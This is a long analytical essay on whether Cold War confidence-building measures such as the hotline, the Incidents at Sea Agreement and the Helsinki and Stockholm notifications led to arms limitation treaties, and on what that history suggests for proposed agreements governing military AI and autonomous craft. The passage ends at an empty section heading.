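# Do Cold War confidence-building measures show that AI measures will lead to treaties?

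## What were the Cold War measures, and did they do their own job?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on modest steps to avoid an accidental war, and also signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this history as evidence that modest AI agreements between rival governments can grow into binding treaties. Judging that inference requires knowing what the steps were and whether they made accidental war less likely.

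A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or a rule of conduct, that makes rivals' behaviour clearer and accidents less likely without limiting their weapons. Governments have taken such steps for centuries. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, according to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The Act created a scheme for announcing military exercises. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 are now called CBMs too. All three govern conduct, so a navy could double in size without breaking the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

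Arms limitation treaties limit or eliminate the weapons themselves. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I in 1972, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles and froze the number of launchers for long-range ones. SALT II (1979) set equal ceilings on long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

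Whether an agreement limits conduct or weapons is separate from whether it is legally binding, though people often merge the two and picture a progression from non-binding promises to binding treaties. The hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were both legally binding from the day they were signed. The American government printed them in its official series of treaties and other international acts, the hotline text as number 5362, *Direct communications link*, and the naval text as number 7379, the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972). Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, points out that the naval agreement did not receive the Senate vote it would need to become a treaty in the American constitutional sense. American lawyers call such a document an executive agreement, and in international law it binds as firmly as a treaty does.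 The SALT I freeze on launchers was also an executive agreement, approved by both houses of Congress, while its companion, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, went to the Senate.

The Helsinki Final Act was politically binding, meaning its 35 signatories committed to it as governments but nobody could enforce it as law. SALT II unintentionally ended up in a similar position when it never entered into force but the two governments still kept roughly to its ceilings for some years as a matter of policy. So a rule about how ships pass each other could be legally binding even when a cap on missiles depended on stated intentions.

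### The hotline

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 showed how long it took the American and Soviet leaders to reach each other, and their representatives signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, Federation of American Scientists copy) establishes a link for "use in time of emergency" and requires each government to keep it working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its own head of government.

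The hotline carried text over teletype machines. The Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* gives the route of the main cable, which ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side gave the other side four sets of terminal equipment to print the messages it received. The embassies delivered the tapes that held the encryption keys. The memorandum did not require either leader to send a message in a crisis, or to be truthful in any message they sent.

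Puscas notes that leaders used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, when each superpower was backing a side and had reason to explain its own movements. France and Britain opened their own lines to Moscow in 1966 and 1967, which is some evidence that governments found such lines worth having. The evidence goes no further than this, because the hotline was meant for rare emergencies and nobody can count the wars, if any, that a few messages prevented.

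### Incidents at sea

The naval agreement dealt with a far more frequent problem, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces. For the first fifteen years of the Cold War, these were mostly in the air, where American aircraft probed the edges of Soviet territory and sometimes crossed them. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one estimate that over 200 American airmen died. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet, and the encounters moved to sea. Ships bumped each other on purpose, and both sides practised mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes over the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

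The United States proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted two and a half years later, in November 1970. A Soviet interpreter later told the Americans privately that naval leaders in Moscow worried that some of their young captains lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for these encounters. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972.

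Its contents resemble a traffic code, with a complaints procedure attached. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the main terms:

- Ships keep clear of each other's formations, and a ship that is spying on another stays far enough off not to endanger it.
- Ships do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Pilots do not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics overhead.
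- Ships use agreed signals when they manoeuvre close together.
- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Each side reports incidents through the naval attachés, the officers posted to the two embassies, and delegations from both navies meet every year to go over the record.

The first of those annual meetings, in Washington in May 1973, produced a protocol extending the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

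Before the 1972 agreement, a Soviet destroyer might cut across the path of an American carrier to disrupt aircraft landings. The carrier could hardly dodge, because it had to hold a steady course while recovering its aircraft. An American destroyer might then move in between, as the USS Walker did in the Sea of Japan to protect flights from the USS Hornet, and the two destroyers might collide. If either crew turned its guns on the other ship, the other captain had seconds to decide whether this was harassment or the start of a battle. Diplomats exchanged notes afterwards, with "mixed results" according to the abstract of *Cold War at Sea*, the doctoral dissertation of David Winkler, the leading historian of the agreement.

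The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required American and Soviet ships to stay well clear of each other's ships when they were launching or landing aircraft. It also barred crews from pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, which the encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* lists as simulated attacks. Ships could also signal each other with short codes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* describes a 2008 US Navy instruction with a table of these codes, in which UY2 means that a ship is preparing for missile exercises and ZL3 means that it has received a signal but not understood it. If a Soviet captain broke the rules, for example by cutting across an American ship's bow, American naval officers took the complaint to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the incident went on the agenda for the next annual meeting.

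The agreement left much unchanged. The destroyer could still follow the carrier for weeks with the same missiles aboard, and Moscow could send three more to join it. The agreement set no minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted them but the US Navy refused, and Moss found the dispute still open 45 years later. At American insistence, there were no rules for encounters between submarines. The agreement applied only on the high seas, not in coastal waters.

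### Did the incidents stop?

By every account, incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The only yearly figures come from Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, who cites the retired American admiral Eric McVadon. There were about a hundred incidents a year before the agreement and forty a year two years into it. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, says that the number "dropped off substantially" over the first decade. John Lehman, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan and hostile to the Soviet fleet, said much the same in 1985.

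Two other totals, from Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's 2017 book, cannot show whether incidents rose or fell after the agreement, though at face value they suggest that it failed. The review gives some 250 adversarial encounters between 1945 and 1972, and over 300 reportable incidents since. The later period is much longer, 44 years against 27, and its total includes encounters with the Chinese navy, which a separate 1998 agreement covers. The earlier total cannot be a full count, because it averages about nine encounters a year, while McVadon gives a hundred a year for the period just before the agreement. The two lists probably record different things, and more minor episodes are recorded once a formal complaints channel exists.

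One weakness of the yearly figures is their starting point. Redden and Saunders report that incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, without an agreement, partly because the United States had complained. Incidents rose again in 1970, when the Soviet Union held an exercise with more than 200 ships. Numbers that vary this much can fall from a peak for many reasons, and US-Soviet relations were improving in 1972 anyway.

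Episodes from bad years are therefore more informative than the averages. In October 1973, seventeen months into the agreement, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. In the spring of 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight incidents in which Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy then considered postponing that year's review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation flew to Moscow on schedule, though it turned down the more lavish entertainment.

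The clearest case came in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreck, and the United States protested through the naval channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets did. Lehman said that the Americans, in turn, changed how their fighters joined up with Soviet bombers after Soviet officers raised it at the annual talks. Relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cuban missile crisis, so a general thaw cannot explain why the two sides acted on each other's complaints.

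Nearly all of this testimony is American. McKinney (2019), reviewing *Incidents at Sea*, accepts Winkler's finding that incidents became fewer and less severe, but complains that the book uses almost no Russian sources. Readers therefore can't tell whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault.

Most of the failures involved matters the agreement did not cover. In February 1988 Soviet warships rammed two American ships off Crimea. The Americans had entered Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage, and the rules for the high seas did not settle who was in the wrong. The two governments dealt with that dispute separately in 1989. Low passes by Russian jets over American destroyers in 2016 and 2017 are harder to excuse, because the agreement did cover pilots' conduct. The annual meetings have still lasted a long time. The two navies held one in Moscow in May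 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

A comparison with China suggests that rules like these work when both sides have something to lose by breaking them. The 1998 agreement between Washington and Beijing is vaguer than the Soviet one, but Redden and Saunders do not blame its wording for the collisions and blockings that followed. They think that the existing rules were adequate and that Beijing sometimes chose to break them to make American surveillance off the Chinese coast more dangerous. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had its own spy ships off the American coast by 1970, and they were as exposed to harassment as the American ones.

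Zhang takes a less favorable view in *Beyond Competition*, a study of the American negotiating records. He argues that each government mainly wanted fewer incidents on terms that suited its other military aims, and that the agreement eased no tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation". He may well be right, but a change of form was most of what the two navies wanted. Navies that shadow each other at a safe distance are still rivals, but they are less likely to start a war that neither government wants. The agreement very probably made such accidents rarer on the high seas, though nobody can say by how much.

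### The Helsinki notifications

The Helsinki measures were weaker. They were part of the Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, and addressed the fear that an army exercise in Europe might hide preparations for a surprise attack or be mistaken for them. States undertook to give advance notice of manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. The other measures were voluntary: notice of smaller manoeuvres and major troop movements, and invitations to foreign observers. Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, sees a further purpose in the duty to give notice, which made it harder for Moscow to stage a sudden show of force against one of its own allies.

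A state whose territory stretched beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European border, which left out most of the Soviet Union. Any state could also avoid announcing an exercise by keeping it just under the threshold.

There is no count of misunderstandings avoided through the Helsinki measures, and their record includes nothing comparable to the naval protest of 1983. Kosaka concludes that the reliance on voluntary measures hampered the whole scheme. The participants soon came to the same view, and at Stockholm in 1986 they replaced the voluntary measures with compulsory notification across Europe as far as the Urals, backed by on-site inspection.

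## Did these measures lead to SALT and INF?

Treaties followed the early measures, and there are two main explanations. One is that the measures helped cause the treaties, because rivals who had kept small promises became willing to make larger ones. The other is that better political relations produced both, and the treaties would have been signed without the measures.

If the measures were stepping stones, they should come before the treaties, and the treaties should borrow from them. Rivals who keep such measures going for decades should also end up limiting their weapons fairly often. If good relations led to both the measures and the treaties, the two should appear together when relations are good, in either order, and measures taken without a political thaw should not lead to treaties. Small steps could come first in either case, because easy agreements take less time to negotiate,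 so the order of events alone can't show that the measures were stepping stones. It can count against that explanation if the supposed first step came too late to influence the treaty.

### The hotline, the naval agreement and SALT

Washington and Moscow signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June 1963. On 5 August, together with Britain, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty followed the memorandum by less than seven weeks, but work on it had started earlier. Test-ban talks began in 1958, and President Kennedy announced the decisive Moscow round on 10 June 1963. The hotline opened on 30 August, so neither leader could have used it to build trust before the treaty was signed.

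Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, traces both agreements to the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown the two governments how close they had come to nuclear war. The history of the hotline proposal supports his account. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposal to disarmament plans that the two sides put forward at the United Nations and in Geneva in 1961 and 1962. It made no progress until after the crisis, when the two governments moved it into private talks.

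The dates give less support to the idea that the naval agreement led to SALT I. The SALT negotiations opened in November 1969, almost two years before the naval delegations first met in October 1971. The Incidents at Sea Agreement dates from 25 May 1972, only a day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I at the same Moscow summit, so it cannot have prepared the ground for SALT I. Moss, in his U.S. Naval Institute article, describes the naval text as "shoehorned" into a summit that produced nearly a dozen agreements. The naval talks might have improved the mood a little, but if Zhang is right that each government was mainly pursuing its other military aims, they produced little trust for the arms negotiators to draw on.

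Two further agreements, both signed on 30 September 1971, reverse the supposed order, because these confidence-building measures grew out of the SALT talks on limiting weapons. One required each side to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. The other modernised the hotline. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Soviet side had asked for safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans offered notifications instead, and the two governments settled these subjects in parallel agreements. Alberque and colleagues also include the naval agreement among those that grew out of SALT, but this is less convincing. The Federation of American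 Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements* dates the US proposal for naval talks to March 1968, twenty months before SALT opened.

Soviet military parity, the expense of the arms race and satellites explain the start of SALT in 1969 better than the 1963 hotline does, and none of them depended on it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987*, a study of Moscow's motives, treats military parity as the necessary condition for Soviet signatures. When behind, Moscow negotiated while it built up its forces. When it negotiated in earnest, its most persistent reason was the need to move scarce resources into the civilian economy. By 1969 it had largely caught up, and both governments were finding the race expensive. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution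 of Cooperation*, points out that satellites also made military forces easier to observe and reduced the need for foreign inspectors on a state's own territory, which had been costly and controversial.

Moss singles out one gesture of good faith from this period, and even that concerned a treaty. Nixon pressed early for ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Moss thinks this persuaded Moscow that he was serious about arms control.

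The link from Helsinki to SALT II is no stronger. President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed the main numerical ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974, nine months before the Final Act. The superpowers had also not much wanted the Helsinki measures, which Darilek credits to neutral and nonaligned states that resented their exclusion from separate talks on troop cuts. President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Four years of announcing military exercises had not built enough confidence to get the treaty ratified after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

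### Stockholm and on-site inspection

The case that confidence-building measures led to treaties is much stronger for the 1980s. It begins with France's proposal in January 1978 for a two-stage European disarmament conference, which would address confidence-building first and then cuts in conventional forces. The conference would include all 35 Helsinki states and cover Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. France hoped to improve worsening international relations. Western governments liked the first stage, provided that the measures were verifiable, while the Soviet bloc wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

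The 35 states argued over the terms at a review meeting in Madrid from 1980 to 1983, while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and, from December 1981, Poland was under martial law. They reached agreement in September 1983, days after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. The conference opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984 and finished on 22 September 1986. Its official end date is 19 September because the delegates stopped the clock to meet their deadline.

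The result was far stricter than the Helsinki scheme. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the full text, and the main changes were these:

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory notice | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Sea landings and parachute drops | Same 25,000 threshold | From 3,000 troops |
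| Foreign observers | Host's choice | Compulsory from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | Above 40,000 troops, only if listed in the previous year's calendar; above 75,000, only if announced two calendar years ahead |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European border | Everything west of the Urals |
| On-site inspection | None | Up to three a year in any one country |

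The inspection rules left the host little room to stall. Suppose West Germany suspected that an unannounced Soviet exercise in Byelorussia involved more than 13,000 troops, and on Monday morning it requested an inspection, naming the area and giving its reasons. Moscow could dispute the reasons, but it had to answer within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country by Tuesday evening. They then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, with their own cameras and binoculars.

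The inspectors could not enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft. No country had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same state. If a government called an exercise without warning its own troops, it did not have to notify the others until the exercise began. Darilek points out that a government could still use such alerts to intimidate a neighbour. The document was only politically binding, like the Helsinki Final Act.

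For decades Soviet governments had treated on-site inspection as spying. Kosaka argues that their acceptance of it at Stockholm paved the way for the INF Treaty of December 1987, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, all of which include inspections. Eduard Shevardnadze, then the Soviet foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that "a historical threshold was crossed". Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, also ranks the Soviet acceptance of inspection among the most important breakthroughs in US–Soviet relations. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts the Stockholm document as the first arms control agreement since SALT II, although it removed no weapons.

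Kosaka's other argument is that the Stockholm talks still functioned when East–West relations were poor. By the end of 1983, every other East–West arms negotiation had stopped because NATO had begun to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. The American and Soviet foreign ministers both came to the opening in Stockholm, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that their meeting there introduced "a certain element of optimism". This is hard to reconcile with the common-cause reading, because if good relations produced the measures, the Stockholm talks should have collapsed along with the others.

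The Stockholm talks produced little until relations improved. The Soviet bloc spent most of the first eighteen months pressing for declarations. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November, and the U.S. Department of State history credits the summit with giving the conference political impetus. Moscow did not signal until the late summer of 1986 that it would accept on-site inspection at Stockholm. Gorbachev had already offered on-site inspection in his January 1986 plan for abolishing nuclear weapons, eight months before the Stockholm delegates finished. The change of policy came from the top of the Soviet government, and it affected the talks on exercises and the talks on missiles within the same year.

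The INF negotiations also had their own history, beginning in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, when the American missiles arrived. Those missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, which gave Moscow a strong reason to trade away its own SS-20s. Talks resumed in March 1985. In October 1986, less than three weeks after Stockholm, Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed eliminating whole categories of nuclear weapons, but they left without an agreement. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, blames the dispute over Reagan's planned missile defences, lingering suspicion and the leaders' different aims for the scale of the deal. But they had nearly agreed on medium-range missiles, and once Gorbachev stopped insisting in February 1987 that missile defence be settled first, the two sides completed the INF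 Treaty in ten months.

The Stockholm agreement gave the two governments a precedent that probably made the INF Treaty's inspection clauses easier to accept, but it does not explain why they decided to scrap the missiles. Under the agreement, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, while negotiators were still working out how each side would check that the other was complying with the treaty. Soviet commanders could see that a visit by foreign officers did no harm. The treaty went much further than the Stockholm agreement. Its inspectors entered missile bases, watched crews destroy the missiles and kept a permanent post at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.

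Kosaka's claim is better supported for the conventional forces treaty, which did borrow from the measures before it. It covered the same area, from the Atlantic to the Urals, and the two alliances negotiated it within the Helsinki framework, much as France had proposed for the second stage of its plan. It is harder to credit the earlier measures with the treaty's timing. Darilek finds "no clear, direct connection" between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements and the treaty, and links the force cuts to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He is not entirely consistent, since the same essay credits the two agreements with helping to pave the way. He also finds it hard to imagine the cuts coming before the agreements.

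Helsinki may have contributed to the force cuts by another route, the human rights provisions of its Final Act. Kosaka accepts the argument of the scholars Daniel Thomas and Sarah Snyder that these provisions weakened authoritarian rule in Eastern Europe, but Darilek thinks the accords had little to do with the revolutions there. If Thomas and Snyder are right, the human rights provisions did more to bring about the force cuts than advance notice of military activities did. Kosaka also cites James Macintosh, a specialist on confidence-building measures, who described the European negotiations as the process that "signalled the end of the Cold War for most Europeans". The negotiations could have signalled that end without causing it.

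A strict confidence-building measure can be harder to agree on than a treaty, so such measures are not always an easy first step toward one. In the conventional forces talks, NATO proposed to ban exercises of more than 40,000 troops except once every two years, and to lock some tanks and artillery in monitored storage. The negotiators dropped these rules from the treaty, partly because they were short of time and the Soviet threat was fading. Darilek concludes that officials also preferred cutting their forces to accepting restrictions on how they could use them.

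### Measures that did not lead to treaties

The force-reduction talks in Vienna are the best test of whether confidence-building measures produce treaties, because they concerned the same armies as the Helsinki notifications. NATO and the Warsaw Pact began the talks in 1973 and ended them in 1989 without an agreement, although both sides were announcing their exercises for most of that time. The conventional forces talks replaced them in March 1989 and produced a treaty in twenty months. By then the notifications had grown stricter, but Soviet policy had changed far more. Nelson attributes the earlier failure to a lack of high-level interest, a lack of perceived threat, and proposals that would have done little about any threat the governments did perceive.

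Confidence-building measures outside Europe have had mostly disappointing results. The ASEAN Regional Forum, founded in 1994 to discuss security in Asia and the Pacific, planned to begin with confidence-building and move on to preventing and resolving conflicts. It has produced no arms limitation treaty, and Kosaka, who recommends gradual steps for Asia, concedes that the forum shows such steps do not always succeed. India and Pakistan have had a hotline since 1971 and agreed in the early 1990s to notify each other of exercises involving more than ten thousand troops, but they have not gone on to limit their arsenals. North and South Korea negotiated a very ambitious package of measures and carried out little of it.

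Krepon explains the South Asian case by distinguishing between avoiding conflict and building confidence. Almost any prudent government will take steps to avoid an accidental war, because they require little sacrifice and don't affect its claims. Building confidence requires leaders who are willing to take political risks over the dispute itself, in this case Kashmir. Darilek reaches a similar view from the European record. He thinks such measures are most useful early in a rapprochement, when there is a little political will but not enough for a treaty. They need some improvement in relations to get started, and they may matter less after a fundamental change.

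Downs offers a more general reason why the early steps are a poor guide to the later ones. Some agreements mainly coordinate behaviour, such as procedures for emergencies at sea or for reporting nuclear accidents, and neither side gains by breaking them. But a government that cheats on a weapons limit while its rival complies may gain an advantage, so each side wants a way to detect and punish cheating. New groups of states therefore tend to start with coordinating agreements. Success with these is weak evidence that the same states can manage limits on weapons.

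Downs also used environmental treaties to test whether soft agreements deepen over time. He compared fourteen that began with wide membership, vague commitments, decisions by near-unanimity and no real penalties with seven that began with fewer members and stronger enforcement. He scored each by how much it had changed what its members did. The typical strict agreement scored about 50% higher than the typical soft one, and nearly a third of the soft ones appeared to have achieved nothing. Downs extended the argument in a 2000 article with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom.

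The comparison is suggestive at most. Downs admits that the scale is crude, and he gives the Washington–Moscow hotline as an agreement that might be impossible to score. Governments may also choose soft terms for the hardest problems, which would make soft agreements look worse than they are. The strict agreements worked by leaving out reluctant states at first, which is impossible in an agreement between two nuclear rivals. Most of the soft agreements did achieve something, so modest beginnings can be useful, but the figures show that they do not reliably deepen.

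### Which agreements survive in 2026?

Confidence-building measures might also matter to treaties by helping them last. Nelson compared just over forty arms control negotiations and agreements from 1945 to 2010, and found that treaties with a wide range of terms, including such measures, were more durable. Her main example is the conventional forces treaty, which she says survived the upheavals of the 1990s because of its intrusive measures. SALT I, which was narrow in scope, did not last. Part of the pattern may arise because governments put more effort into treaties they already intend to keep. Her finding also concerns terms written into a treaty, so it does not show whether a hotline leads to one.

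Since Nelson wrote in 2013, most of the treaties have gone:

| Agreement | Type | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Confidence-building | In force |
| Notice of missile launches (1988) | Confidence-building | In force |
| Vienna Document (1990), successor to Stockholm | Confidence-building | Russia stopped exchanging information in 2023 |
| Open Skies (1992), mutual surveillance flights | Confidence-building | The United States left in 2020, and Russia followed |
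| INF (1987) | Arms limitation | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| Conventional forces (1990) | Arms limitation | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023 |
| New START (2010), successor to START I | Arms limitation | Expired in February 2026 |

The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as its terms provided, so its end does not contradict Nelson's finding. New START is harder to reconcile with her finding, because it included inspections and thousands of notifications, yet Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Alberque and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the two countries had no arms control between them for the first time since 1972.

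The measures that lasted were modest ones between two governments. Alberque and colleagues found the same in their history of launch notifications, where simple bilateral agreements survived and more intrusive schemes often failed. The Vienna Document and Open Skies required much more, including detailed data on armed forces and flights over national territory, and they broke down along with the treaties. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has outlasted SALT I, INF and New START, but it has not led to a new treaty.

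## What do those who cite this history for AI claim?

Writers on AI use the Cold War history to support three claims: that confidence-building measures for AI are worth having even if no treaty follows, that they lay the groundwork for binding limits, and that they are what governments can still agree on when treaties are out of reach. Only the second claim depends on earlier Cold War measures having helped cause treaties such as SALT and INF, and these writers make it least often.

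### Preventing accidents without a treaty

The proposal to borrow these measures for military AI took shape around 2020, when the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote about it with Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney in the journal *Orbis*. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, then listed possible measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

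Those who cite this history argue from the risk of accidents. If an autonomous vessel fires on a foreign ship, the foreign government can't easily tell whether national leaders wanted the attack or the software did something its commanders never intended. Governments have had similar doubts about human crews, but software makes them worse. A drone that has lost its radio link may also go on fighting after leaders have agreed to stop. Even rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that starts or continues this way.

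Horowitz and Scharre do not predict that treaties will follow. They treat arms control as a separate subject outside the scope of their paper, and offer their measures as "preliminary concepts" for discussion. They call some of these measures building blocks for further dialogue and cooperation. In their account of the Cold War, the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement led to the Helsinki measures, not to a weapons limit. They do describe the Incidents at Sea Agreement as part of SALT I, which makes it look closer to a weapons treaty than it was.

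They also say that if the United States showed other countries how it tests military AI, those countries might field fewer unsafe systems, but rivals' weapons would also work better.

After working at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, Horowitz made modest claims for the naval precedent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". He expects an AI version to work best in peacetime, and he thinks Washington will be wary of any measure that reveals its capabilities or makes Chinese systems more reliable.

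His evidence that the two countries can agree at all is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested a similar pledge in 2021, and they explained that most states would sign only if it already matched how they planned to make launch decisions. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance. The statement therefore shows only that Washington and Beijing can agree about AI when neither has to give anything up.

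### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre's proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement" is the closest to a Cold War model. It would cover incidents like the one over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, when a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone in international airspace, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this conduct would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. American officers could then have complained through the naval channel, but the agreement gave them no such claim for a drone.

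Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, finds similar gaps in the rules between the United States and China. The two countries' 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It has a rule against shining lasers at the other side's personnel, but none against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls.

His article summarises a longer CNAS study, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The table compares the main proposals from that study and from Horowitz and Scharre with the 1972 terms.

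| 1972 agreement | Proposed rule for autonomous or uncrewed craft | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Ships keep clear of formations and of carriers handling aircraft | Craft follow agreed rules when near other ships and aircraft | Both |
| No mock attacks or lights aimed at ships' bridges | No blinding of sensors or of control and communication systems | CNAS study |
| Agreed signals for manoeuvring | Radio frequencies for reaching uncrewed craft, and a signal that operators have lost control | CNAS study |
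| No equivalent | Markings that show how autonomous a craft is | Horowitz and Scharre |
| Notice of dangerous activity, normally three to five days ahead | Information about deployments in disputed areas | Horowitz and Scharre |
| Complaints through attachés, and a yearly review | Talks between the militaries, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress | Horowitz and Scharre |
| No equivalent | Areas closed to autonomous craft, or to armed uncrewed ones | Both |
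| No equivalent | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, submarines or aircraft | Both |
| Legally binding | Useful even if not legally binding | Horowitz and Scharre |

Most of these rules govern conduct that the other side can see, as the 1972 rules did. A frigate's crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they can't read its code. The CNAS study counts a craft's position, movements, markings and radio broadcasts among the things a rival could check. A rival would find it much harder to tell whether a person or a program is steering, or what the craft will do if attacked. A navy could therefore label its craft falsely, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that the proposed markings would work only if governments had strong reasons to be truthful.

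The ban on nuclear-armed drones would limit weapons as well as conduct, so it is closer to an arms limitation than to the 1972 agreement. Horowitz and Scharre thought it might be feasible because, as far as they knew in 2021, no country had deployed such a weapon, although Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The CNAS study also recommends the ban, even though it lists nuclear cargo among the things a rival could not easily verify.

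Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that punish whoever breaks them. For example, if every country declared that its autonomous craft would never shoot first but would always return fire, no country would gain by testing the declaration, and if all the craft behaved as declared, none would start a battle. As a warning, they cite a rule that failed in the First World War. The old law of the sea required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed the submarines to attack, and the incentive to break the rule was too strong for it to last.

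Even a well-drafted agreement would do little against deliberate harassment. The CNAS study concludes that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the Black Sea collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to violate them. Shugart adds that governments may find it useful to leave drones exposed in a crisis. Shooting one down kills nobody, so a government can show resolve without forcing its rival to retaliate. The study therefore proposes letting either side suspend the rules at any time, except for the nuclear ban. An agreement on those terms could still reduce honest mistakes and give officers a basis for complaints in ordinary times, when the 1972 agreement was most useful.

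In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued for US–Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI. Horowitz and Scharre report that he used the Incidents at Sea Agreement as his example. His article is evidence of interest in the precedent within part of the Chinese military, but not of government policy. According to the CNAS study, Beijing tends to treat military communication links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour and to regard trust as a condition for verification, whereas Western governments hope to build trust through such measures. If the study is right, China may want relations to improve before it accepts confidence-building measures.

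### Groundwork for binding limits

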